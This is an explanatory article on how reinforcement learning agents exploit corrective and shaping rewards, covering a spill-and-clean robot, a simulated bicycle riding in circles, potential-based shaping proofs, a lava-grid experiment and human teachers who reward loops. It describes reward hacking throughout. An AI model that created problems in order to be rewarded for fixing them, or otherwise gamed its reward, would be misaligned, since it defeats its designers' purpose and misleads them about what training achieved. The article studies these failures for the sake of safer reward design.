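# How agents exploit sequences of corrective rewards

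## How a corrective reward can become a target

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward set by its designer. A single reward is often too rare or too crude to teach the program well, so designers add others, such as a bonus for making progress or for correcting a mistake. But if a program is rewarded for correcting a mistake, it can earn that reward by making the mistake first, and a program that looks a few steps ahead may learn to do so. Researchers have found versions of this problem in systems ranging from a simulated bicycle in 1998 to language models in 2025 and 2026.

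### A robot with a bucket

The robot works at night in an office. It is the *agent*, the thing that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The *state* is the part of the agent's situation that matters for what can happen next. Here, that is whether the floor is dry or wet and whether the bins are full or empty. At each step the robot takes one *action*. It can wait, spill water from its bucket, clean up a spill, or empty the bins, which ends the shift. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "clean if the floor is wet, otherwise empty the bins".

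After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. Its job is to empty the bins, for which it receives 10. The designer dislikes puddles and adds a penalty of 1 for each spill. But this penalty gives the robot no reason to clean up afterwards, because cleaning doesn't restore the lost point. So the designer also adds a reward of 3 for each puddle cleaned.

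What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the next, and so on. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and it sets how much a delay costs. With γ = 0.95, emptying the bins now is worth 10 and emptying them one step later is worth 9.5.

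The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy, averaged over any chance in the environment. This office involves no chance, so the value is just the return. Under the policy just quoted, a dry floor has a value of 10. A wet floor has a value of 3 + 0.95 × 10 = 12.5, because the robot cleans first and then does the bins. The wet floor is therefore worth more than the dry one, even though the designer wanted fewer puddles.

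### Spilling in order to clean

The robot loses only 1 in going from the dry floor to the wet one. Each round of spilling and cleaning therefore earns −1 + 3 = 2, and the floor is dry again, so the robot can repeat the round. With a discount factor of 0.95, each round is worth −1 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.85, counted from the moment of the spill. Repeating this forever gives a return of 1.85 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 19, which is nearly double the return from the bins.

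| What the robot does, starting from a dry floor | Return if cleaning pays 3 | Return if cleaning pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empties the bins at once | 10 | 10 |
| Spills, cleans, then empties the bins | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Spills and cleans for ever | 19.0 | −0.5 |

With a reward of 3, the best policy never empties the bins. The problem gets worse as the robot gives more weight to future rewards. For a robot with γ = 0.9, the endless series of rewards is worth only about 8.9, so the best policy is to empty the bins immediately.

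The fine and the payment for cleaning are both *corrective rewards*, which a designer adds to the main reward to guide the agent, compensate it or get it to repair something. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term more narrowly, for a reward that makes up for a change in the agent's goal. The short post *Indifference and compensatory rewards* uses both "corrective" and "compensatory" for the same reward.

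The robot's deliberate spill is an example of *positioning*, which means taking an action because it leads to a later corrective reward, when the action does nothing for the task itself. "Because" here doesn't require scheming, only that the action would no longer be part of the best policy if the designer removed the corrective reward. Fetching a mop after a genuine accident also leads to a corrective reward, but it isn't positioning, because it dries a floor that would otherwise have stayed wet, which is what the designer meant to reward.

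Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned in a footnote that a clever agent scored on the dirt it cleans up will bring in a fresh load every morning. In a later edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe an office robot that makes work for itself in the same way. They call this reward hacking, their term for solutions that satisfy the formal objective but miss its purpose. They add that, from the agent's point of view, this is simply how the environment works, and the loop is as valid a way to earn reward as any other.

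The simplest fix is to make the reward for cleaning no larger than the penalty for spilling. If both are 1, a round of spilling and cleaning nets zero before discounting and loses 0.05 after it. The robot still gains by cleaning up an accidental spill, since it gets 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 if it cleans before doing the bins and 10 if it leaves the puddle. When there are bins to empty, the cleaning reward could be as high as 2.07 without starting the loop, because each round also delays the 10 points for the bins. When the robot has nothing else to do, any cleaning reward above about 1.05 starts the loop.

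The repair works only if the robot is penalized for every puddle it can earn a reward from. If the robot learns to prop the door open on rainy evenings, the rain makes the puddle and the robot receives no spill penalty, so even a reward of 1 is a net gain.

Designers can also cap the reward, though Amodei and colleagues remark that the cap may have to apply to the total and not to each step. It does in the office example, where a limit of 3 points per step changes nothing, but a limit of 3 points per night on cleaning rewards lets the robot gain from only one spill, after which it empties the bins. *Intelligent Agents* recommends a more thorough fix, which is to reward the condition the designer wants instead of the act of cleaning, say with one point for each clean square of floor at each step. That condition is difficult to measure, since, as Russell and Norvig had already noted, it is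 harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. Amodei and colleagues also observe that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its points by shutting its eyes. Designers still reward events largely because events are easy to count.

### Same ending, different pay

Any scheme of corrective rewards can become a target if the agent can change the sum of its corrections by taking a different path to the same real outcome. The scheme is harmless if the sum is the same on every such path.

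Take two ways for the robot to spend three steps. It can wait, wait again and empty the bins, or it can spill, clean and empty the bins. Both end at the same moment with empty bins and a dry floor, and both earn the same main reward. The corrections add up to 0 on the quiet path. On the busy path they add up to 2 when cleaning pays 3, and to 0 when cleaning pays 1. (Discounting turns that last 0 into −0.05, so the robot can still change the sum, but only to its own loss.)

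*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) studies rewards in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. It calls a reward *finitely conservative* if its discounted sum is the same along any two finite paths with the same first state, last state and length. The term comes from physics, where the energy needed to cross a conservative force field depends on the end points and not on the route. The definition requires equal lengths because discounting would otherwise make almost every reward fail to meet it. Potential-based shaping, a kind of corrective reward introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), always meets this definition. It gives the agent the difference between numbers assigned to successive states.

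Passing the finite test is not a complete guarantee. If a path forks and the branches never rejoin, the test cannot compare them because they never share a last state, yet one branch may give far more reward than the other. Jenner and colleagues therefore work mainly with a stricter condition, under which any two endless paths from the same starting state must yield the same sum of rewards. Deciding what counts as a "real outcome" also takes judgement. In the mathematics, the outcome is the last state, but in an office somebody has to decide whether that state includes the water bill and wear on the floor. If it includes wear, a floor that a robot has mopped four hundred times in a night may not be in the same state as before.

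The spill-and-clean loop closely resembles what philosophers and economists call a *money pump*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. Alex starts with computer C and 100 dollars, makes three trades that each look like an improvement, and ends with computer C and 97 dollars. In the office example, the loop is in the designer's reward scheme, and the agent profits from it.

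### Preferring one thing now and another later

The cleaning robot's behavior is odd but consistent over time. Before the spill, it plans to spill and then clean, and once the floor is wet, it still prefers to clean.

Some agents are *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that what they prefer now for a later moment conflicts with what they will prefer when that moment comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers to spend the money on one more small treat. This person never saves anything, even though the plan never changes.

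Discounting by a constant factor does not produce this kind of reversal. Suppose someone must choose between 500 dollars today and 505 tomorrow. With a daily discount factor γ, they prefer the 500 if 500 is more than 505γ. Delaying both payments by a year multiplies both values by γ³⁶⁵, so the preference stays the same. People who would take the 500 today, but would wait for the 505 if both payments were a year away, are not discounting at a constant rate.

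Even with a constant discount factor γ, a reinforcement learner's current preferences can conflict with its later ones if someone changes its reward in between. For example, suppose a robot earns 10 for emptying the bins tonight but will earn 10 for leaving them alone tomorrow. Tomorrow's policy has no value under tonight's reward, so the robot has a motive to block the change if it can. Compensating the robot for the change of goal is meant to remove that motive.

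### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The table covers only which behaviour would be best for the robot under a given reward. A robot in training may not learn that behaviour.

In a simple form of training, the robot estimates the return that follows each action in each state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries others, and adjusts its estimates toward the returns it actually gets. Suppose that cleaning earns a reward of 3 and that the untrained robot cleans up half of its spills and otherwise goes straight to the bins. The return is 10.9 when it cleans up a spill and −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 when it doesn't. The average is about 9.7, which is less than the 10 it gets for emptying the bins without spilling first, so the robot learns a lower estimate for spilling. If it stops experimenting at that point, it will look well behaved, even though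 its reward is as faulty as before. If it had cleaned up two spills in three, the average would have been just over 10, and spilling would have ended up with the higher estimate.

A proof about the best policy is therefore evidence about whether a danger exists under ideal learning. A clean training run is only weak evidence that the reward is sound, because a longer run, or a learner that explores more, may find an exploit that the first run missed. Amodei and colleagues reported in 2016 that trained agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. They added that an agent that has found an easy source of reward is unlikely to stop using it. The robot's estimates support this. Once its estimate for spilling is higher than its estimate for emptying the bins, further rounds raise the spilling estimate from 10.9 for a single round toward 19 for an endless series, while the estimate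 for emptying the bins stays at 10.

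## The bicycle that rode in circles, and when shaping rewards are safe

The office robot is made up, but in the late 1990s a program riding a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen learned a very similar trick. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first stage of the project, in which the program only had to stay upright. At each time step it received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of that tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. On average it fell about 500 times before it learned to balance, and the researchers stopped the training once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

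*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) then set a harder task, to balance and also ride to a goal. The first experiments added a shaping reward, a corrective reward meant to make a task easier to learn. The program earned a reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

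On each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer to a goal outside the circle and then 100 metres farther away. The agent earned reward for approaching the goal and received no penalty for riding away. Riding away was a case of positioning, because it put the bicycle back where it could earn the approach reward again. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that the behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

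A corridor of four squares with a goal at the far end is enough to reproduce the problem. Each step between squares, forward or back, gives a reward of −1, and the step from the fourth square into the goal gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. To encourage the agent to move toward the goal, the designer adds 3 for every forward step between squares. A forward step now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step gives −1, so a round trip earns a total of 1 and returns the agent to where it started.

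Now suppose the designer gives each square a number, its *potential*, and adds the new square's potential minus the old one's to the reward for each step. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the squares and 9 for the goal, a forward step still earns an extra 3. But a backward step now loses an extra 3, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

| What the agent does, starting from the first square | No shaping | 3 extra per forward step | Potentials |
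|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Goes straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Makes 100 round trips, then goes to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potentials add 9 to every trip from the first square to the goal, whatever route the agent takes, while the forward bonus adds more the longer the trip takes.

### The theorem and its converse

Ng and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the shaping reward is

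F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. If the designer adds a reward of this form, every policy that is best in the shaped task is also best in the original task, and the reverse holds too. The designer can choose any potentials at all, including silly ones.

The proof takes a few lines. Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy from then on. These numbers, known as Q-values, obey the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

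Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the main reward for the step, E averages over chance, and max picks the best next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the total reward for that step in the shaped task, so the numbers Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfy the shaped task's Bellman equation. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so these numbers are the shaped task's Q-values. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and doesn't change which action is best.

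The same subtraction works for any fixed policy. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best in one task therefore falls 2 points short in the other, so an agent that learns a nearly optimal policy with the shaping rewards is just as close to optimal without them.

Another way to see the result is to add up the shaping rewards along a single path. Over three steps they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

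Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the two cancel, which is called *telescoping*. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, and the shaping adds −Φ(first state) to the return of every policy.

A loop can still earn a small shaping reward. If a state's potential is negative, a loop of L steps that returns to it earns (1 − γᴸ) times the size of that potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. The theorem does rule out a policy that raises its total return by looping. From any given state, the agent will collect −Φ(s) in shaping reward whatever it does, so a loop only brings some of that reward forward.

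The office robot shows how exact the form has to be. Suppose the dry floor has a potential of 1 and the wet floor a potential of 0, with γ = 0.95. The shaping reward is then −1 for spilling and 0.95 for cleaning, but also −0.05 for every step on which the floor stays dry, a penalty few designers would think to include. A round of spilling and cleaning comes to −1 + 0.95 × 0.95 = −0.0975. Two steps of waiting come to −0.05 − 0.95 × 0.05, which is also −0.0975. With a penalty of 1 for spilling and a reward of 1 for cleaning, the two paths differed by 0.05.

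The theorem also has a converse, which people often quote without its condition. Ng and colleagues showed that the potential form is necessary to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, since any other added reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For any shaping reward without this form, there is some task, with some dynamics and main reward, in which it makes the wrong policy look best, but the designer's task may be a different one.

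In the corridor with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, stepping forward and back forever under the forward bonus is worth about 10.8, while going straight to the goal is worth about 91. The bonus therefore does no harm here, even though it is not a difference of potentials. But if the reward for reaching the goal is 5 instead of 100, going straight there is worth only about 10.0, and the agent does better by stepping back and forth. A designer who knows the goal reward can tell whether the bonus is safe, but otherwise the bonus needs to be a difference of potentials.

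*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Designers still use rewards without the guarantee, and some now have language models write them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that its rewards carry no guarantee, because they aren't required to have the potential form. It notes that even if the agent can't collect a milestone bonus repeatedly, the bonus can still change which of two routes the agent chooses. A bonus at every step is worse, since it can give the agent a reason to put off finishing.

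### A head start for the learner

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping can help a learner even though it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It has the same effect as changing the learner's initial Q-values. Suppose two learners each keep a table of Q-value estimates. One receives the shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives only the main reward, but its estimates in each state start at the potential of that state, Φ(s). Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates, so the second learner's estimates always exceed the first's by Φ(s). If both choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, they behave identically.

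A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. Bahrpeyma says the equivalence is limited to tabular learners that choose actions in certain ways, and cautions against assuming it for neural networks in general.

On this reading, the ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, and Ng and colleagues suggested approximating it. In one of their test grids, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so they estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

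Even the ideal potential can fail to help if the learner starts with the wrong estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the true values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid, so that the best moves gave a reward of exactly 0 and all other moves gave less. When the initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 1 makes untried actions look better than the best move, so the agent keeps trying them. Starting at −1 makes a mediocre move look good once the agent has tried it, so the agent can get stuck with it. Initial estimates at or very near zero worked much better.

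Initial estimates are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potentials instead. This doesn't change the best policy, but it does change which early moves look like improvements. The method has a drawback in tasks that end, because the potential at an ending has to stay at zero. The whole constant is therefore added to the reward for the last step, as a large bonus or penalty for finishing.

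### Endings and potentials that change

The rule about endings comes from the term that remains after telescoping, γᵀΦ(last state). This term shrinks toward zero in a task that never ends, but it stays in the sum in an *episode*, a run that stops at some point. An agent that can choose between endings can then choose the one with the higher potential.

Suppose reaching the goal in the corridor gives a reward of 5, and a ditch beside the fourth square also ends the ride but gives no reward. There is no discounting. The designer sets the goal's potential to 0 but carelessly gives the ditch a potential of 9, the same as the fourth square. From the fourth square, riding into the goal gives 5 + 0 − 9 = −4 and riding into the ditch gives 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, so the agent's best move is now to ride into the ditch.

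*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) shows that in such tasks the theorem requires the potential at the end not to depend on the agent's last action. The usual way to ensure this is to set the final potential to zero at every ending, good or bad. Müller and Kudenko explain that shaping subtracts on each step the potential it added on the step before. No step follows the last one, so a potential added there would remain in the total.

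Potentials that change during training need similar care. A designer may want to revise them as the agent improves, but, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out, the earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential stays the same. They showed that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward uses the potential as it stands at the moment of each visit:

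F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent leaves s at time t. When it arrives in s′ at time t + 1, the shaping reward adds Φₜ₊₁(s′). When it leaves s′, the reward subtracts the same value, so the two cancel.

The more obvious rule would use the same version of the potentials for both halves of a step, but then the rewards would no longer cancel. Suppose the agent arrives on a square with a potential of 8, and the designer lowers that potential to 5 before the agent leaves. The agent receives 8 on arrival and loses 5 on departure, for a net gain of 3 (ignoring discounting). If the reductions are predictable, the agent can gain reward by being on the affected squares when they happen.

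Many learning programs also store old experience and train on it again later, which is another way the potentials can become mismatched. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes only the potential of the state the agent enters and keeps the old potential for the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. If it recomputes both from the current potentials, each round of training has a valid shaping reward, but the learning problem changes slightly from round to round.

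The theorem is harder to apply when the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its value estimates or the contents of its memory. The reward for the same move from the same square then varies with what the agent has learned, so the agent can't predict it from the square and the move alone. Bahrpeyma argues that a designer can at best recover the theorem in a much larger problem, whose states include the learner's estimates and stored data as well as the outside world. A policy that is best in that larger problem need not be best in the original one. A potential that changes on a schedule fixed in advance doesn't raise this difficulty, because the designer can add the time to the state.

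Bahrpeyma describes a weaker guarantee, from a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues, for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential only ever rises during training and has an upper limit, the agent that is best under shaping eventually comes within any chosen margin of the original optimum. This is because the potential's increases must eventually become small, leaving the agent little to gain from raising it further.

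### An attempt to turn any reward into a potential

Potentials are an awkward way to give advice because they require a number for every state. Someone watching a robot would struggle to provide those numbers, but can easily say that a move was good. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to solve this problem. The adviser could give rewards in any form, and the program would convert them into potentials while it learned.

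To make the conversion, the program learns a second set of estimates alongside its Q-values. These give a value Φ(s, a) for each pair of state and action, learned with the negative of the advice as the reward. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), using the latest values at each moment. Once the second set of estimates has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −advice + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging shows that the shaping reward then equals the advice on average, so the agent receives the adviser's full reward. The method also appeared to keep the theorem's protection.

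*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, identifies the mistake in the proof. From any moment t onward, the shaping rewards sum to −Φₜ(s, a). In the original theorem, this sum depends only on the state, so it shifts the values of all actions equally. Here it also depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best. To correct for this, the agent has to add Φₜ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions. The 2015 proof instead added back the initial value Φ₀, which is right only for the first step. Since the program started with Φ₀ = 0, there seemed to be nothing to correct.

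Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a 2-by-2 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.3. A bad adviser gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent that receives this advice directly earns 1 by finishing and about 1.10 by stepping away and back forever. Over 50 runs, the agent trained with the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. Nobody had noticed the problem because the original tests had used only good advice.

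The corrected method found the best policy even with the bad adviser, but with a good adviser it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The correction adds back the latest values of Φ, which positive advice has pushed further below zero than the values that shaped the earlier rewards. This discourages the moves the adviser recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues then left the reward unchanged. Their agent learns its Q-values from the main reward, and the advice only biases its choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero over training. Bad advice can't change the final policy, because by then it has no influence. In their tests, good advice sped up learning. But they chose how fast the weight fell according to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, it reached zero after 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the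 advice is good would have to guess the rate.

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, can distract it as badly as the bicycle's reward did. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one kind of bonus leads the agent to keep seeking out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls". Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several safe conversions of such bonuses on this game. One of them lets the agent collect its bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. None of these conversions did better than the unconverted bonus.

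Their method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. Suppose one action leads to 10 points of main reward and no bonus, and another leads to 8 points and a bonus of 5. The second now looks better, 13 to 10. ADOPS deducts slightly more than 3 from it, which brings its total just below 10. A potential-based reward would have to add the same amount to both actions. ADOPS leaves the second action with a bonus of almost 2, which is too small to make it the better choice.

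This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues' converse, since ADOPS uses information about the particular task, namely how much main reward each action leads to. Forbes and colleagues' theory assumes these values are exact, but in practice the agent has to estimate them while it learns. If it wrongly estimates that the second action leads to 11 points, ADOPS will protect the wrong choice. Even with estimated values, the method beat the plain exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee assumes training ends in a stable policy.

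### Half a point for stepping into lava

The proofs so far concern which policy is best, but an agent still has to find that policy by trial and error. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model as a source of potentials, stresses that the theorem does not cover learning speed. A bad potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from the useful parts of a task, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

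Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how large this gap can be. Their agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A wall blocks its way in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The reward for reaching the goal is close to 1 if the agent is quick and as little as 0.1 if it uses all 324 allowed steps. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares.

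They trained it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than a second network, the critic, predicted. They compared the main reward alone, a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and a potential based on the shortest walkable path. Both potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. In another group of runs, the agent received a bonus for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, much like the bicycle. Including some variants, there were 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of reward, task and view. They fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs began.

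Suppose an agent is halfway to the goal, on a square with a straight-line potential of −0.5, next to lava. The lava ends the episode, so its potential must be 0, and stepping into it gives an immediate shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Over the whole episode, though, the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total of 1 whether the agent dies or arrives. Only the main reward differs, and it is clearly higher for arriving, so the theorem holds and the best policy avoids the lava.

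A new agent hasn't learned the totals yet. Under Wiewiora's equivalence, which strictly covers only tabular learners, an agent with this shaping behaves like an unshaped one that initially values being alive on the halfway square at −0.5 and being dead at 0. When it happens to step into the lava, the result is half a point better than it expected, so it becomes more likely to do so again.

| Reward during training, lava task | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view | Final success, 7 × 7 view | Final success, 5 × 5 view |
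|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 22.5% | 18.7% | 76% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% | 61% | 71% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% | 93% | 89% |
| Bonus for progress, no charge for retreat | 7.7% | not run | 0% | not run |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths, the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in the lava, and brought no clear gain in learning speed. The shortest-path potential also raised early deaths, but it led the agent through the gap, and the agent learned faster than with the main reward alone. The gain in speed was only just statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The analysis of deaths was exploratory, though Khabibullaev and Dandekar had derived the prediction from the mathematics.

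They also tried to fix this by lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava. This did not improve learning, and early deaths came to 56.3 per cent. Since the lava's potential has to stay at zero, lowering the potential of the squares next to it increases the shaping reward for stepping from them into the lava.

Training can therefore be unsafe even when the optimal policy is safe. The theorem compares the returns of whole episodes, but PPO updates the policy using short stretches of reward and the critic's current value estimates, which are wrong at first. Once the critic has learned that a living agent on the halfway square still has half a point of shaping to come, the lava's 0.5 no longer exceeds the critic's estimate, and in the ideal case the updates are the same as without shaping. By then the agent has died many times, which wastes computing time in a simulated grid but might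 destroy a physical robot.

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus, across the two tasks, learned to reach the goal. In almost every test episode the agent went round in a loop, so it rarely died. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, at least as much as reaching the goal. The bonus used the same distance measure as the straight-line potential. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the goal was enough to bring back the circling seen in 1998.

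One result remains unexplained. In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential also ended up in loops and never learned, although all 10 agents without shaping did learn. The negative potentials seemed a likely cause, because they give the agent a small reward at every step, even when it only turns on the spot. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected an undiscounted reward of about 2.5 to 2.8, against 2.1 for one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potentials, which turns the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of the ten new runs still got stuck. They suspect that the critic cannot learn the shaped values from such a narrow view, or that PPO's rescaling of rewards causes the failures, but they tested neither explanation.

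## Human teachers who praise a learner for returning to the path

Faulty bonuses can come from human teachers as well as from formulas. People who train a learner by praising and scolding each step often reward it for going in circles.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, recruited 39 people online to help train a school of virtual dogs. The dogs moved on a three-by-three grid of tiles, with the start at the bottom left and a house at the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, so a dog could get home in four steps. The other four tiles were garden. Each participant saw 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move from every tile. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1). The instructions said the dogs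 should learn to go into the house by staying on the path and out of the garden.

Ho and colleagues then added up each person's responses to six moves that form a loop. The dog walks three steps along the path, turns down through two garden tiles, and steps left onto the tile where it started. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, and the average was +1.20.

### What a return-maximising dog would do

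Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, scolds every wrong one, and gives the dog treats when it enters the house. Stepping out of the garden onto the path counts as correct. The six-step loop then earns four praises and two scoldings, or 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. A four-step loop is even better for the dog because it also earns 1. From the second path tile, the dog goes up, right, down into the garden, and left onto the path again.

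Some participants used a different rule and praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. The table shows the highest discounted return a dog can get under each rule, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| What the dog does from the start | Praise for correct steps | Praise for any step onto the path |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight into the house | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Repeats the six-step loop for ever | 3.7 | 3.7 |
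| Repeats the four-step loop for ever | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Paces between the first two path tiles for ever | 0.3 | 10.0 |

Under either rule, the best policy never enters the house. Stepping into the garden is a case of positioning, because the dog accepts a scolding to reach a tile from which it can earn three more praises.

These figures assume that a scolding exactly offsets a praise. In a longer 2019 article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues checked this by asking participants what a dog would prefer. Of the 39 participants, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. The researchers then counted a loop only if the participant had rewarded every step of it or had judged that a dog would welcome that mix of feedback. By this measure, 36 of the 39 had still created at least one loop.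 Sixteen participants were in a group that mostly praised any step onto the path, and only five of them had not mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand.

Loops were about as common with physical feedback as with verbal feedback. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and 36 of those 40 gave feedback that contained loops. The other half used a purely verbal scale, from a harsh scolding to strong praise, and 35 of those 40 did.

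### Teachers who could see the dog learning

Ho and colleagues also had people train a single dog over several "days", since teachers don't usually judge isolated moves by 24 different dogs. In one experiment, 37 people trained a dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, then walked the six-step loop on the eighth day. Of these people, 24 gave the loop a positive total, and the average total was +0.67. In another experiment, 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was +0.19, not distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps had fallen but was still about 0.43 per step.

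The hardest test used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran it three times, with 180 people each time, and assigned each person one of six learning programs. Four programs maximised their return, two by planning ahead with a map of the garden and two by trial and error. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. Training lasted ten days, with at most ten steps a day. In one version the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

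All six programs learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at teaching the full task to the programs that treated feedback as evidence. The return-maximising programs tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house, and programs that were better at maximising reward tended to do worse at the task. All six did learn the full task from simulated teachers who gave a high reward for entering the house and otherwise only punished wrong steps.

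The participants had been told their bonus depended on how well the learner did, yet they did not cut their praise when a program exploited it. In the first of the three runs, they praised the planning programs slightly more than the trial-and-error ones. Ten short days may be too few for a teacher to work out what has gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that people never adapt.

### Praise as a message

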